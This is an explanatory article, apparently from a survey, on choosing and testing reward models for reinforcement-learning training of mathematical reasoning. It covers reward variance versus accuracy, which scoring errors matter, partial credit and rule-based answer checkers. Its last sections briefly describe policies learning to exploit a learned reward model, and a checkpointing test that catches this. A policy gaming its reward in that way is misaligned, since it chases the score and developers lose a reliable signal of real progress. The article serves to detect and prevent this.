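After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because it is largely due to the compressed model, which the researchers included to prove the point, and the study used only a few reward models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94.

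High variance is also not enough if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. Its own score rose the most in training, but the true reward did not rise to match.

The same rule applies to a plain answer check, which gives only 1 or 0. At a pass rate of p, its variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. On a hard problem, training with a learned reward model that separates better attempts from worse ones could therefore be faster at first. Razin and colleagues saw something similar when training on some imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward for the first couple of passes. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could fall.

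### Which errors matter in training

Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some mistakes do no harm in training and a few help. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt.

- A wrong score usually makes little difference if it is below the policy's average score at the start, because training already discourages that solution. The exception is when the solution is one of the best.
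- A wrong score for a solution that the policy almost never writes also has little effect.
- Too low a score for a mediocre solution can speed up learning if the policy writes such solutions more often than good ones. With an accurate score, the policy may settle on the mediocre solutions for a long time.

The last case is a reason to avoid partial credit in mathematics. Suppose a policy often sets up a problem correctly but rarely gets the right answer. A reward of 0.5 for the set-up can steer the policy towards unfinished solutions. Shang and colleagues found this kind of effect when they rewarded partly correct outputs.

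They also adjusted ranking accuracy to give more weight to harmful mistakes. The adjusted versions typically predicted training results better, but the correlation could still be weak.

Different pairs of responses also seem to predict results in selection and in training. Wen and colleagues sorted responses by true quality and tested which pairs predicted later results. Pairs of a middling and a poor response were the most informative for best-of-n, while pairs of a top and a middling response were the most informative for PPO. The researchers attribute this to PPO moving the policy further towards high-quality responses, where the reward model has to make finer distinctions.

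### Answer checkers as the training reward

Most developers no longer train with a learned reward model on problems that have reference answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rewards from rules or verifiers as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical reasoning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training for DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, began with such rewards and ended with imitation and preference-based training to improve its language.

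*VERIFY-RL* (2026) gives two reasons for choosing a rule-based reward: a policy can learn to exploit a neural reward model during long training, and the extra model adds complexity. The paper also tried bonuses for good intermediate reasoning, such as naming the right rule of calculus. Together these bonuses added 1.0 point, but they were also rule-based, so the result is evidence against elaborate rules rather than against learned reward models.

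Aggarwal and colleagues compared rule-based and model-based answer checkers as training rewards. The choice of checker made little difference when the training problems mostly had numerical answers, but it mattered much more when the answers were complicated mathematical objects. Both checkers read the reference answer, so this experiment measures the value of accurate checking. It doesn't test whether a reward model that works without the reference answer could do as well.

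There is a strong case for using checkers where they work, because their mistakes mostly concern the form of an answer, while a learned reward model can be wrong about anything that influences its score. Learned reward models are still useful for training on proofs and other problems without a reference answer, and for groups in which every attempt is wrong, as in the work of Gan and colleagues.

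### Tests for selection and tests for training

For selection, the best test is to measure best-of-n accuracy on a pool from the policy the developer will use, at an n their compute allows, and compare it with majority vote. If they have not chosen a policy, the next best is a list test with errors from many models. Results from Kim and colleagues support this for small policies and school mathematics.

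For training, a public benchmark score is useful mainly for ruling out poor reward models. The developer can then test the remaining ones on groups of solutions from the policy they intend to train:

- Pairwise accuracy within each problem, averaged over all pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, measures whether the scores point in the right direction.
- The spread of scores within each problem, compared with the spread over all problems, measures whether the differences are large enough to learn from. The share of groups with nearly equal scores is worth reporting too.
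- Both measures should come from a later version of the policy as well, because a reward model that works at the start may stop working as the solutions improve.

None of these replaces a short training run with each of the two or three best candidates. The developer should save several versions of each policy during training and measure their accuracy with an answer checker, on problems that appear in neither the training data nor the benchmark. If the reward model's average score keeps rising after the checked accuracy stops improving, the policy is learning to exploit the reward model, and the developer should keep the last version saved before that point.
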